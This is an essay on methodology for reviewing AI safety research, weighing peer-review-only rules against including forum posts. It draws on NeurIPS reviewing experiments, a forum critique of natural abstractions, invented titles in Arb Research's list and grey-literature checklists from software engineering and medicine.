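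Three days after the paper appeared on arXiv, Wyeth (2025) linked to it in a LessWrong post of the same name, which also appeared on the Alignment Forum. He explains there that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, hadn't found one, and investigated the question with Hutter. Reviewers who read the forum can therefore find preprints that a keyword search misses, even if they don't count the posts themselves.

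Arb Research's team first tried using a language model to select relevant links and assign them to research agendas (groups of work with similar aims or methods). This left systematic gaps, so the team used a looser automatic filter, and people then reviewed and reclassified the links by hand. The team divided about 70 agendas among its members, who spent around two hours on each. They asked 10 friends in the field to review the draft, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise.

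The team's methodology page gives the number of links collected as over 2,000, over 3,000 and 3,300 in different places, and the number kept as about 700 or about 800. The share kept could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 40 per cent.

The list has also grown quickly, from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team says they "looked harder and the field has grown". They estimate that the field grows about 20 per cent a year, which would have taken 200 links to fewer than 300 in two years. If that estimate is even roughly right, most of the increase came from looking harder, and the three totals are a poor measure of growth in AI safety research.

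### Where the theory on the list appeared

Four of the agendas cover most of the theory discussed so far: agent foundations, tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. Research on tiling agents is about how an agent that modifies itself or builds successors could keep its goals. The page *Natural abstractions* describes that agenda, which includes natural latents, as a theory of how minds learn concepts and how one set of concepts could translate into another. The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's programme and includes infra-Bayesianism.

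The headings give these agendas 30 entries, and 28 titles appear under them. Arb Research lists titles and most authors but no venues. Sorted by where each work is known to have appeared, the 28 look like this:

| Agenda | Refereed | Preprint only | Forum or blog only | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Tiling agents | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Natural abstractions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
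| Learning-theoretic agenda | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All four | 4 | 6 | 14 | 4 |

This sorting is provisional. Some of the preprints may have a refereed version that is hard to find, or may get one later. Three of the four unclear works, two by Demski on trust and one by Sam Eisenstat on a theory called condensation, may have been reviewed at a small alignment conference, and reviewers could disagree about whether that counts as peer review. The fourth has only the surname "Rosas" as its title.

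Half of the 28 entries are forum or blog posts. A peer-review-only rule would keep between four and eight entries, depending on how many of those with unclear status were peer-reviewed. A rule that also admitted preprints would keep at least ten.

The rule would also change what kind of work remains. The refereed entries are Neth's article, Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, and two papers under natural abstractions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* appeared at ICML in 2024 and argues that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* apparently came out in a machine-learning journal and is about comparing how people and machines represent things. Both are relevant, but they come from mainstream machine learning and cognitive science. A reviewer who followed the rule would have these two papers on natural abstractions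 but nothing by Wentworth, whom Arb Research names first among the people working on the topic.

The 14 forum entries vary in kind. One is the LessWrong page that collects every post on infra-Bayesianism, so a single entry represents a large body of work. Another, Wyeth's "UAIASI", seems to be a sequence of posts. Altair's report on a fellowship programme and his essay on whether agent foundations is mathematics or science each count as one entry. None of these is comparable to a paper with theorems, and a reader who sees only the totals won't notice the difference.

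### Why the list and the census don't match up

These numbers can't be compared directly, because there is no reason to expect "agent foundations" in the conference census to match exactly either Arb Research's heading of that name or its four theory agendas combined. The agent foundations heading has 10 of Arb Research's roughly 800 links, or about 1.3 per cent, which is almost exactly the share in the census. Using that heading alone would suggest that including forum posts makes no difference. All four theory agendas together have 30 links, or nearly 4 per cent, which would suggest that including the forum triples the share of theory.

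The census and Arb Research's list also select works differently. The census includes every paper from its three conferences. Arb Research's team read all the year's Alignment Forum posts and kept the ones they considered worth listing, under "some outputs" headings. The six forum posts under agent foundations may therefore not be all that researchers wrote on the topic that year. The Arb list also leaves out topics such as misuse and policy, and it covers one year, while the census covers eight.

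Duplicates are another problem. The census gives each paper one subdomain, but Arb Research deliberately lets a work appear under several agendas. For example, a post on keeping an AI system aligned while it improves itself appears under both "tiling agents" and "supervising AIs that improve AIs". The capability evaluations section lists two works twice each. One is a literature review that appears once under its authors' forum names and once under their full names, probably because the team collected both a post and a paper.

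More fundamentally, the people counting AI safety research don't agree on what it is. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, had to write its own definition. Its *How we define AI safety* explains that the subject has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main repositories and no widely accepted standard for what to include. Two careful teams could therefore report different shares even if they searched the same sources.

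A fairer comparison would use Arb Research's list alone and sort the other 770 or so links by venue in the same way. If half of them were refereed, which is only a guess, a peer-review-only rule would cut the four theory agendas' share of the list from about 3.5 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent. The team has released its data, so the sorting would take time but little skill.

Adding forum posts to an existing collection of papers and classifying them all by the same rules would also help. In an update to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the creator of the database that Claude helped build says he is working on a way to include LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs, starting from an existing public dataset of alignment research. The census team also mentions forum posts as a possible extension.

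### A trend that changes direction

Including forum posts can change whether a field appears to shrink or grow. The clearest example comes from a bibliographic database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released in 2020. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They aimed for near-complete coverage of work in traditional formats that safety organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. They also collected about 570 other items less thoroughly, including older work, blog posts and research from elsewhere.

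They expected the number of papers on technical safety to rise from 2019 to 2020, and found that it fell:

| Technical safety items counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional formats, safety organisations only | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Traditional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

"Traditional formats" here includes preprints and institutional reports as well as peer-reviewed papers. The table therefore compares academic-style documents with web posts and doesn't isolate the effect of peer review.

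It's slightly unclear what the figures 125 and 161 cover. Riedel and Deibel write that the numbers would be higher for 2020 if they included web content, then give the two figures as counts of "such papers". The most natural reading is that these are totals for traditional and web items from all organisations, which would mean the database has 33 web items for 2019 and 79 for 2020. They could also be totals for safety organisations only, or counts of web content alone. The overall number rises on every reading, though possibly by as little as 7 per cent.

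Riedel and Deibel warn against giving the rise much weight. A typical blog post is a smaller unit of research than a typical paper, and they say they included posts very haphazardly. They left web content out of their charts for that reason.

The first warning can be put into numbers. Suppose a web item counts as a fraction $w$ of a paper. On the natural reading, the two years come out equal when:

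$$92+33w=82+79w$$

This gives $w\approx0.22$, so technical safety research grew in 2020 if a post counts for more than about a fifth of a paper, and shrank if it counts for less. Under the other readings, the threshold is between about 0.28 and 0.64. Posts range from short comments to the first statement of a new theory, so reasonable people could pick a weight on either side of the threshold.

The second warning is harder to deal with. People who collect posts unsystematically probably notice recent ones more easily than old ones, which alone could produce a rise from 33 to 79. The count of papers has the opposite bias, because Riedel and Deibel found many of them by asking organisations for lists or checking the references in review articles, and both methods are slow to pick up the latest work. They thought this bias might be large, but it didn't explain why papers on strategy and governance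 showed no similar fall.

The database lists a preprint under the year it first appeared, but moves it to the year of publication once a journal or conference has published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore counts as a 2020 paper, although it was publicly available in 2017. Apart from some blog posts, all of MIRI's 2020 entries are papers it had released as preprints several years earlier. Dating these papers by their first appearance would make the fall in 2020 steeper.

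The fall is also much smaller when the count includes all organisations, so some of the fall depends on whose work the database tracked. One reader pointed out that the database included a paper with DeepMind co-authors but left out another from the same year by the same first author, which had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The reply was that the database had no easy way to track researchers who didn't belong to a safety organisation. Many theorists who publish on the forums work independently, so a database like this could miss them even if it treated posts and papers equally.

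Riedel and Deibel considered whether the fall was due to the pandemic, papers missing from their data or a real shift towards blog posts, but found no strong evidence in their data for any of these explanations. The fall was mostly in conference papers, which the pandemic could have explained, but conference papers on strategy and governance increased in the same year.

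## Whether informal sources make a review less rigorous

People who defend a peer-review-only rule usually say that it keeps a review rigorous. "Rigorous" can mean at least three things: that the works in the review are correct, that another team could repeat the search, or that the reviewer judged the works impartially. A review can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. If a theorist's friends compiled a list of her theorems, every theorem might be correct, but nobody could repeat the selection or call it impartial.

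Refereeing is mainly supposed to help with correctness, and most of the evidence about it comes from machine-learning conferences.

### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers into two committees and had both independently decide on about a tenth of the submissions, chosen at random. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report on a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

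| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row gives the proportion of papers, $2p(1-p)$, on which two committees would disagree if each accepted a realistic share, $p$, at random. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but each still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate was 26.6 per cent.

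Much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After the researchers removed the effect of reviewers' general generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

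ICLR hasn't run an experiment like this, but its scores are public. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a statistical model to the scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, simulated two independent committees for each paper, and compared their decisions. The committees disagreed on an estimated 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement, below the observed 26.6, so the true rate at ICLR may be higher. Huang is an independent researcher, and the paper is a recent preprint that a peer-review-only rule would exclude.

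This kind of randomness does less harm to a literature review than one might expect. If unlucky draws of referees are equally common in every subfield, a review limited to peer-reviewed papers misses some good work but still represents the subfields in about the right proportions. Many of the omissions are also temporary. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared in other high-quality venues.

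A review limited to peer-reviewed papers can misstate each subject's share of the research if conferences treat some subjects more strictly than others, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted about 50,000 ICLR papers into topics and compared papers with the same average score. At a score of about 5, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6 per cent and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6 per cent. Those are the extremes, and the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points in 2026. The area chairs who recommend decisions may have good reasons for the differences, and the team doesn't claim otherwise. Agent foundations was almost certainly too small to appear in this comparison, which required at least 50 papers per topic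 at each score.

### What the disagreement doesn't show

The NeurIPS experiments don't show that refereed papers are unreliable, though critics of peer review sometimes cite them as evidence of this. Suppose that 40 of 100 submissions contain no errors, and that two committees each accept 20 of those 40 at random. On average, 10 papers will be on both lists, so half of each list would change with a different committee, much as at NeurIPS, even though every accepted paper is correct.

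Cortes and Lawrence also write that "Consistency does not imply correctness." For instance, two committees could agree perfectly and both accept a false theorem because neither had read the proof.

The 2021 chairs' accounts of the split decisions fit the more charitable interpretation. In 48 per cent of responses, they described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement between the committees. In some other cases, only one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. NeurIPS normally accepted a paper in the experiment if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. Of the 203 papers with split decisions, it rejected only four for that reason. Most of the disagreement was therefore about merit, although this count includes only flaws that somebody noticed.

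### Whether referees check the proofs

Whether referees check the mathematics matters more for agent foundations, but they often don't, and conferences don't require them to. On the 2021 NeurIPS review form, reviewers chose one of five confidence levels. Only those who chose the highest level stated that they had checked the mathematics carefully, and those who chose any of the lowest three stated that they had not.

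*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reproduces the instructions to reviewers at ICML 2026. Reviewers had to read the body of each paper but not necessarily the appendices, where the full proofs in theory papers usually appear. A theorem can therefore pass peer review at a leading conference without any referee reading its proof. The paper also cites an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

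Published papers contain plenty of mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, a refereed machine-learning journal. The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in mathematics and formulas. It found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8 per cent of the ICLR papers, 30.8 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 36 per cent of the TMLR papers. These rates are estimates, because a language model will raise some false alarms. TMLR had the highest rate even though it asks referees to concentrate on whether the evidence supports the claims rather than on how important the paper is. Its papers may simply be longer, which would give the checker more to find.

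Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used software to check more than 65,000 mathematics papers on arXiv. The error rate varied by field from 3.6 to 13.6 per cent, and was 6.1 per cent in category theory. Seven of Euler's papers also had errors. Rivin's sample mixes papers that have passed peer review with papers that haven't, and *To Err Is Human* examined only published work. Neither study compares reviewed papers with unreviewed ones, so they don't show how many errors referees remove, but they do show that a peer-review-only rule can't guarantee correct mathematics.

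Errors can also survive in papers that conferences single out for praise. The position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences accept and highlight flawed research and need a formal way to correct it. In one example, critics showed that a theoretical result was meaningless because one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than the result.

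This evidence doesn't transfer easily to other kinds of refereeing. A referee for a mathematics journal often spends months on a paper, while a conference reviewer has a few weeks for several. Refereeing in philosophy differs even more. When Schwarz reviewed the paper on functional decision theory, he judged definitions and arguments, and planting errors in machine-learning papers doesn't test how well philosophers do that. Even ICML handles conceptual work separately. Its 2026 track for position papers had its own reviewers and received 743 of the conference's 24,661 submissions.

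A peer-review-only rule probably raises the average quality of a review's sources somewhat, since the NeurIPS committees agreed on most of the weak papers. It gives much less assurance that any single proof is correct, and there is little evidence either way for conceptual arguments.

### What forums offer instead

Scrutiny on a forum is voluntary. Readers can comment on a post, vote on it, or reply at length in a post of their own. LessWrong also holds an annual review, where users write short assessments of posts at least a year old and vote on which ones have held up.

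Someone writing a literature review can read the criticism of informal sources because it is public, often with the author's answer beneath it. In 2021 NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers, but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. If Schwarz, a philosopher, had not blogged about his referee report, nobody outside the journal would know why he had doubts about functional decision theory.

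But forum scrutiny is uneven. Arb Research looked for critiques of the research agendas on its 2025 list by following links between LessWrong posts, checking citations in Google Scholar and searching by hand. It reports that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and that its own coverage of them is probably poor. A post may have no critical comments because it is sound or because nobody has read it carefully.

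### A critique of natural abstractions

The most thorough critiques on the forums are longer than most referee reports. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote one in March 2023 about Wentworth's work on how minds form concepts. *Natural abstractions* restates his main claims, formally proves some of his theorems, and criticises the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

One dispute concerned a result that Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Let $X_0$ be the original message and $X_n$ what the $n$th person hears, where each person hears only the one before. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. It can't increase along the line:

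$$I(X_0;X_1)\ge I(X_0;X_2)\ge I(X_0;X_3)\ge\dots\ge0$$

Since it can't fall below zero either, it must level off. Roughly, the theorem says that whatever information survives a very long line is carried by quantities that each step passes on exactly:

$$f_n(X_n)=f_{n+1}(X_{n+1})$$

In physics, for example, collisions in a sealed, insulated container of gas soon scramble the particles' positions and speeds, but the total energy stays the same.

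Wentworth wanted to support a stronger idea. LessWrong's topic page *Natural Abstraction* describes the information that matters far from a system as usually "much lower-dimensional than the system itself". A gas has an enormous number of particles, but for most purposes a few numbers, such as its energy and volume, are enough to describe it. If the world generally works like this, different minds might settle on the same few summaries, and people could hope to find human concepts inside an AI system.

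Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that several of the agenda's key claims lacked theoretical support. The theorem does leave a gap here, because it doesn't establish how many quantities survive. If everyone in the line repeats a thousand-word message perfectly, the theorem still holds, but the entire message survives, so the information is no simpler than when the first person said it.

Wentworth replied in the comments that he basically agreed, and that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. His intuitions from physics had led him to assume that there would be few exactly conserved quantities in practice, which he now thought was arguably false in general. He was less apologetic about the informality of his work. He thought researchers who don't yet know the right formal framework should sketch as much as they do know.

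The critics also doubted that more theory was the best way to find out whether different minds learn the same abstractions. They were concerned that more than three years of work had included no major empirical tests.

This exchange did several things that people expect of refereeing. The critics found an unsupported step, and Wentworth conceded it in public. Chan wrote a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, and Lang wrote one for another of Wentworth's theorems, which extends a classical result about when a few statistics can summarise a large sample. Few conference reviewers would write out an author's proofs. The post had 26 comments, and three users later assessed it in LessWrong's annual review. Another community member, who had studied Wentworth's work independently, also found the technical ideas oversold and thought the three authors' critique better than his own.

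However, no one had to write the critique, and it came years after the work began. Its authors were alignment researchers themselves. A statistician from outside the field might have asked different questions, perhaps about how much of the theory was already in the literature.

A literature review that included Wentworth's early posts but missed the critique would present a claim he has largely abandoned. A peer-review-only rule would exclude both the posts and the critique.

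### Referees chosen by a funder

Outside experts have occasionally refereed agent-foundations research for a funder. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was considering a grant to MIRI and asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to assess some of MIRI's papers. The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 even though it wasn't impressed by the work. In its published explanation of the grant, it compared the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

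In 2017 the foundation made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding gave *Logical Induction* a very positive assessment. The two verdicts are compatible because the reviewers assessed different papers.

A weakness of these assessments, shared by journal reviews, is that the public doesn't know who most of the reviewers were. They also covered only a few papers, and the second verdict depended heavily on one person. But they show that a paper can get expert readers from outside its author's circle without going through a journal. A literature reviewer could reasonably treat *Logical Induction* as better examined than an ordinary preprint.

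### The case against forums

The examples so far make forums look good because they concern prominent work. Most posts get far less attention. An editor has to find referees for any paper that reaches that stage, however obscure the author, but a post by an unknown theorist may get two comments and no check of its mathematics. If a reviewer's quality standard is "posted on a forum with open comments", posts that nobody read will meet it.

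Votes don't replace peer review. A reader can vote for a post because it is well written, timely or by a friend, and LessWrong gives established users more powerful votes. Most votes come soon after publication, before anyone has had time to work through a long proof, and they remain when somebody later finds a mistake. The critique of Wentworth's agenda had 246 points, so the community does reward some criticism, but an outsider can't tell from the score whether the critique is right.

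The most serious objection is that forum readers may share the author's assumptions. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community". Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues examine web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

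If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a post's large readership is much weaker evidence that it is sound than people usually assume. Someone might learn about AI risk on a forum, take a job on the advice of people from the same community, do research with its funding, and then vote on other members' posts. A hundred such readers aren't a hundred independent checks, because they could all miss the same mistake, especially in a premise they accepted before they joined. People who find the premises implausible have probably stopped reading, so the most helpful objections may never appear in the comments.

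Their argument is about the community's culture, and they don't measure how often its posts are wrong. It also applies to some claims much more than others. A shared belief that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic could easily distort forecasts or judgements about which problems are worth studying, but it has much less effect on judgements about whether a proof is valid. Readers of a specialised philosophy journal share assumptions too, though its editors can at least look for a referee who rejects those assumptions.

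Authors can also edit posts after readers have commented on them. Turner labels his later notes, but an author could rewrite a paragraph without saying so and make a critic appear to be attacking a claim that was never in the post. A reviewer who cites the post may find a year later that it no longer supports the citation.

Language models make all of this harder, because anyone can now use one to produce a plausible theory of agency, with definitions and equations, in an afternoon. LessWrong's moderators restrict model-written text and use a detector, but detectors make mistakes, and theorists have limited time to read. If there is more empty theory, careful readers may stop opening posts by people they don't know, and newcomers' work would then get even less scrutiny.

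Conferences have a similar problem with their referees. ICML 2026 tested two policies for reviewers, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for limited purposes. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using one, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. A detector classed only about half of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, although detectors can mistake polished human text for a model's. Acceptance rates were almost the same under the two policies, at 27.0 and 26.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore give little reason to think that the policy changed decisions, but readers can no longer assume that a person wrote the reviews of a refereed paper.

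The average refereed paper has probably been scrutinized more carefully than the average forum post, though a few heavily discussed posts have had more scrutiny than most papers. Including posts in a review therefore lowers its minimum standard unless the reviewer checks each one, for instance with a quality checklist.

### Four invented titles

Arb Research's list for 2025 contained an error that many readers missed. The team used language models to help collect and sort links and to extract details such as titles and authors. Soon after the list appeared on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that all three titles listed as outputs of AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, seemed to be invented. One was "Learning Representations of Alignment". The links led to real work with different names.

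The section also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", but this one did not exist. Its web address contained the words "example-critique", and the commenter concluded that a language model had written the entry as a placeholder.

The commenter, who called the company's papers "our actual outputs", supplied the correct titles. The section now lists those three papers and no longer includes the false critique. Another reader asked how much AI had helped write the review. The team answered that people had written all of it and that the methods section described the specific uses of language models.

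The team had been fairly careful. It says it gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. It had also asked about 60 outside readers to review the draft. Neither the team nor these readers caught four false titles in one short section. The person who caught them apparently worked for the company, and would have noticed at once that the papers weren't theirs.

The commenter also wondered how many other sections had the same problem. At least one, on synthetic data, probably does. As of July 2026, it credited a paper on "inoculation prompting" to Said Boulite and colleagues, while another section of the list credited the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. It also gave Haotian Jiang as first author of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, while a shorter form of that title appeared elsewhere in the list under Jiaxin Wen. The synthetic-data section's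 credits are probably the wrong ones, because its own list of people who work on the topic included Wichers and Wen but not Boulite or Jiang.

Public comments led to quick corrections of the entries that somebody complained about, but not to a complete check of the list. This is a typical weakness of forum correction, which depends on a knowledgeable reader noticing an error and reporting it.

The episode is weak evidence about the quality of forum research, though. The false titles came from how the team compiled its list, and the work behind three of the four links was real. A team that let a language model extract details from journal articles could make the same mistake under a peer-review-only rule. If its review appeared in a journal, a reader who spotted the error would have to persuade the editors to publish a correction.

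### Repeating the search

Whether another team can repeat a search depends on how well the reviewers recorded what they did, and hardly at all on whether the works they found were peer-reviewed. A dated Scopus query and a complete download of a forum are both easy to describe and run again. In the 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, the count of Alignment Forum posts was easier to reproduce than the first count of arXiv papers, which depended partly on what the team happened to have read.

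Informal sources make a search harder to repeat when reviewers collect them casually, as Riedel and Deibel admitted to doing with blog posts. Arb Research drew partly on Twitter and on other people's collections of links, so another team following the same description would probably end up with a different list. But Arb Research published its code and candidate links, so other people can check how it chose among the candidates even if they can't repeat the search.

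Edits and deletions are a problem specific to forums. arXiv keeps earlier versions of a preprint, so a reviewer can cite a specific version and know that readers will find the same text. In this respect, an unrefereed preprint is more dependable than a forum post and about as dependable as a journal article.

### The reviewer's own judgement

A peer-review-only rule makes one kind of favouritism harder. Referees have already judged quality, so the reviewer can't use it as a reason to include a friend's weak paper or leave out a rival's strong one. Someone who reviews forum posts has to decide which of several thousand deserve a place, and the people best able to do this are often forum members who know many of the authors.

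Arb Research's list shows how close these ties can be. The team thanks Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner, among others, for their help, and all three work on agendas that the list covers. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the review, also funds several of the agendas. The team discloses all this, and there is no sign that it affected the choice of entries. Expert advisers with no such connections would also be hard to find in a small field. Still, a sceptical reader cannot rule out a bias that the team may not have noticed.

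A peer-review-only rule still leaves the reviewer many decisions, including the search terms, screening criteria, labels, and any exceptions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used such a rule but still had to decide which papers were motivated by a need for safe AI, and they included several famous works that hadn't been refereed. The rule also relies on referees to judge quality, and referees' scores at NeurIPS in 2014 were about half personal opinion.

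Choosing the rule is a judgement that can favour one side. Anyone who knows AI safety can predict that excluding the forums will make existential risk look like a smaller part of the field, and that including every post will make it look larger. A reviewer with strong views on that question could choose the rule that gives the answer they prefer, even if they then apply it consistently to every paper.

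## How a review can include informal sources under stated rules

Reviewers in medicine and software engineering also need work that has not been peer reviewed, and they have written rules for using it. Reviewers of AI safety research can adopt most of these rules, but the quality tests need some changes before they can be applied to theoretical work.

### Guidelines from software engineering

Software engineers share much of what they know in blog posts, talks and company white papers. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, explain how to review such material alongside refereed papers. They based their advice on 24 papers about grey literature in other fields and on their own earlier reviews.

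They don't think every review should include grey literature. Reviewers should first answer seven questions, and even one "yes" is a reason to include it:

- Is the subject too complex to settle from the formal literature alone?
- Does the formal literature have too little evidence, poor evidence, or no agreement on how to measure outcomes?
- Does context matter to the subject?
- Is the goal to check scientific results against practical experience?
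- Is the goal to use research to challenge practitioners' assumptions, or the reverse?
- Would either industry or academia benefit from a synthesis of what both know?
- Have practitioners written a lot about the topic?

This standard is easy to meet. Garousi and colleagues admit that almost any topic in software engineering would get a "yes" on the question about context. Agent foundations gets a "yes" on the second question because so little of the work is in refereed venues.

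They also suggest leaving grey literature out of reviews of mature, purely academic topics, such as the mathematics of formal methods (ways of proving that software meets its specification). Practitioners write little about that mathematics, so a review that skips their blogs misses little. This reasoning doesn't apply to agent foundations, which is just as mathematical, because much of the subject is found on forums.

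Searches of the open web need a stopping rule. Garousi and colleagues, who got 1.33 million Google hits in one of their own reviews, allow reviewers to stop when new sources no longer add ideas, after a fixed number of results, or when they have extracted all the evidence. But a forum has a finite list of posts, so a reviewer could realistically go through all of them.

The most widely reused part of the guidelines is a quality checklist with 20 questions, each worth up to one point. Four questions concern the authority of the author and publisher, six the method, four objectivity and two novelty. The date, the discussion of related sources, the impact and the type of outlet get one question each. Nobody controls the quality of grey literature before it appears, so reviewers use the checklist to judge it afterwards.

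Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five sources about automated software testing. A source loses only one of the 20 possible points for being a blog post. One blog post lost that point and still scored 13, while an undergraduate thesis that received the point scored 12. All five sources would pass with a pass mark of 10, which Garousi and colleagues offer as an example.

They wrote that they knew of no such review in software engineering, including their own, that had used so thorough a checklist, but later teams have used one. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), the reviewers used a version with 15 questions and sorted grey sources into bands by score. A source with at least 12 points could support a major theme, while one with 9 to 11 points needed support from refereed work where possible. They removed 34 of the 194 items they assessed. They also removed three grey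 sources that team members had written, so that nobody's assessment of their own work entered the analysis. Excluding the team's own work would be a useful rule in a field as small as alignment theory.

The weight other teams give the outlet depends on how many other questions they keep. *Generative AI for Software Architecture* (2025) gave blog posts a zero for outlet and rejected any source that averaged below 0.5. On a four-question checklist, for instance, a post would lose a quarter of its possible marks to that zero. Reviewers who shorten the checklist therefore have reason to check how much of a post's score depends on where it appeared.

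### Cochrane's rules for medical reviews

Published medical trials tend to report larger benefits than unpublished ones, so a reviewer who reads only journals may overestimate how well a treatment works.

To reduce this bias, Cochrane's *Searching for studies* calls it "highly desirable" to search grey literature, such as reports, theses and conference abstracts, and to ask researchers about unpublished studies. Reviewers must document the search, including who searched which sources, when, and with what terms. They must also justify any restriction on publication format, which would include a peer-review-only rule. Cochrane generally advises against such restrictions because any information about an eligible study may be useful.

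The Cochrane handbook (2024) also says reviewers should set their eligibility criteria in advance. A reviewer who publishes them before searching can't adjust them after seeing the results.

Cochrane can be flexible about publication format because it is strict about study design. A review of a drug may accept only randomised trials, and a trial described in an unpublished report is still a randomised trial. Conceptual research has no equivalent criterion, so a reviewer who drops the peer-review requirement needs some other test of whether a forum post belongs in the review.

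### The AACODS checklist

Librarians often recommend a shorter checklist, AACODS, which Jessica Tyndall of Flinders University in Australia created in 2010, according to Charles Sturt University's *Grey Literature*. Its name comes from its six criteria. Library guides from A.T. Still University and SA Health Library phrase the questions roughly like this:

| Criterion | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | Who is responsible for the work, and are they credible? |
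| Accuracy | Does it have a clear method and authoritative references? Does it agree with other work on the topic? |
| Coverage | Does the author state the limits of the work? |
| Objectivity | Can the reader detect bias? |
| Date | When did it appear? |
| Significance | Does it add something unique? |

Monash University's *Evaluating and appraising grey literature* explains that grey literature needs appraisal because it usually hasn't had the same quality checks as refereed work. The guide adds that reviewers should ideally hold grey literature to the same standards as everything else. A reviewer who follows this advice would score refereed papers too. Otherwise, readers can see which forum posts scored badly but can't tell whether the journal articles would have done better.

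The question about agreement with other work is hard to apply to theoretical papers. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *Functional Decision Theory* because they disagreed with the standard theories, so a reviewer who applied the question literally would mark the paper down for accuracy and then credit it for significance. It is fairer to ask whether an author acknowledges and explains the disagreement. Schwarz's complaint that the paper dealt poorly with existing work would still count against it.

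### A database that didn't require peer review

Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database, in which adding web posts turned a falling trend into a rising one, accepted unrefereed work from the start. They relied on other criteria:

- The challenge of making transformative AI turn out well had to motivate the work, and the work had to inform that challenge substantively. They excluded papers that someone would probably have written anyway.
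- It had to contain substantial material on safety as well as on what AI can do.
- Its intended readers had to be researchers. A popular book could qualify if it had enough research content, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did.
- It had to meet a low threshold of seriousness, which anything accepted by arXiv would pass.

They say that these criteria don't assess quality. That is nearly true for papers, but they accepted blog posts only if the posts had become notable in the community, a requirement they didn't apply to preprints. This was a practical compromise, because they couldn't document every post about AI safety and didn't want to leave out the influential ones.

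The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thought the database had a different bias, favouring large organisations such as DeepMind, particularly at the expense of junior PhD students. He cited the two papers mentioned earlier, which have the same first author. The database included only the one with DeepMind co-authors. Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, whatever their size, and that small ones were more likely to answer his emails. He and Deibel had also tried following citations, but found too few new papers per hour of work.

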